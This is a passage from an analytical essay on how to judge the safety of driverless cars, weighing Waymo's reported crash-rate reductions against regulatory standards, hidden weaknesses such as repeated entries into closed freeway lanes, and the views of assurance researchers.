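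The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to describe the ODD and set acceptance criteria for the residual risk within it. Its indicative figure is one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, confirming this from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 links each authorisation to particular locations and circumstances. It also requires safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

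### The argument from outcomes

Someone could instead judge safety by how often the cars crash, without relying on the four premises. If a fleet has driven far enough with fewer injuries than human drivers would have caused on the same roads, its developers may not need to prove that their data were representative. Burton and Herd accept accident rates during operation as indirect evidence of whether a specification has gaps.

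Waymo makes this argument with its own data. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles driven up to January 2025 with a human benchmark based on reported crashes in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo has since claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), which does not give the mileage or method behind these figures.

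Comparing crash rates is the right approach, because raw counts can mislead. *California to Waymo* (2026), published in Land Line, a magazine for lorry drivers, reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Waymo runs by far the largest fleet, so this count alone does not show that its cars are worse than others. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

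The main difficulty with the human side of the comparison is that many drivers never report minor crashes. Companies have to report theirs, so researchers must estimate the missing human crashes to compare the two. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries, which police usually learn about. If Waymo avoids difficult streets or withdraws its cars in storms, the human benchmark should also exclude driving in those conditions. Outsiders can check some of this, but they depend on the company for data on how far, where and when its cars drove.

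The reported advantage is large, so moderate errors in the benchmark would not remove it. If the true human injury rate were half of Waymo's estimate, an 82% reduction would become a 64% reduction. The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries overall on the roads in the comparison is therefore fairly strong, though it would be stronger if independent researchers had full access to the data.

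### A good average and a serious weakness

Waymo's low crash rate and its repeated entries into closed lanes can both be real. Let ρ be the fleet's crash rate divided by the human rate on the same driving. If h_g is the share of the human crashes that would happen in part g of the domain, and ρ_g is the ratio in that part,

ρ = sum over g of h_g × ρ_g

No term can be negative, so

ρ_g ≤ ρ / h_g

An 82% reduction means ρ is 0.18. The table shows the worst ratio a single part of the domain could have, given this average.

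| Share of human injury crashes in that part | Highest possible rate there compared with humans |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.36 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 18 times |
| 0.1% | 180 times |

The average rules out poor performance in any large part of the domain but provides very little evidence about small parts. If closed freeway lanes account for 0.1% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have, Waymo's cars could be 50 times as dangerous as human drivers there. If the cars had 0.13 times as many injury crashes as human drivers everywhere else, the overall reduction would still be 82%.

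Crash statistics may also miss a weakness completely. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries into closed lanes, so those entries do not raise its injury rate, although the workers may have been lucky. Kusano and colleagues used miles that Waymo drove before it opened freeways to passengers later in 2025, so their result is not evidence about its freeway passenger service.

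If human drivers would otherwise make the same trips, a well-measured average reduction of 82% is a strong reason to let the whole service continue. It does not support extending the service to a new type of road or leaving a known defect unfixed. The average may also be out of date, because the miles come from many software versions and a single release can introduce new behaviour, as happened with the school buses.

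Total injuries can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Suppose human drivers on a freeway would injure ten passengers and no road workers in a year, while driverless cars would injure four passengers and one worker. Total injuries would fall from ten to five, but the workers would be worse off. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren note that a definition of acceptable safety may limit such transfers and the risk in specific situations, as well as the total risk. The California DMV mentioned workers in active construction zones when it banned Waymo from freeways, so its decision is compatible with the cars having a good average safety record.

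### Where developers, Koopman and assurance researchers differ

Waymo relies on its safety record and, according to Potter, called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", but the DMV described them as recurring. The repeated entries after the June remedy support the DMV's description, even if each one affected only a tiny share of trips. Waymo and the lorry developer Aurora have also published parts of their safety cases. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren find these too general to apply directly. Two of the three work for Zenseact, which also develops driving software.

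Koopman is less willing to accept a good average as proof that a system is safe. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the law professor William Widen argue that safety also includes meeting legal and ethical constraints and a car's ability to enforce its own operating limits. In Rodriguez (2026), *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, he says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that what matters is what happens after a citation.

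The assurance researchers Burton and Herd doubt that anyone can yet make a convincing case that the most complex systems are safe, and recommend starting with simpler conditions. Gyllenhammar and colleagues are more optimistic and set out an argument with 20 goals, including a numerical risk limit and a claim that the car stays inside its ODD. But they list open research problems for 11 of them, such as how to estimate reliably what the perception system can do, so the two groups disagree more about what will become possible than about what engineers can prove today.

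For a known weakness, direct evidence is easier to obtain than a proof of all four premises. Waymo could gather such evidence about closed lanes in its supervised freeway tests. If California wanted 95% confidence that a car enters a closed lane at fewer than one in 1,000 closures, then by the rule of three the car would have to pass about 3,000 closures in a row without entering a closed lane. These would have to be different closures, with varied signs, cones and lighting, because repeated passes of the same closure would not be independent tests.
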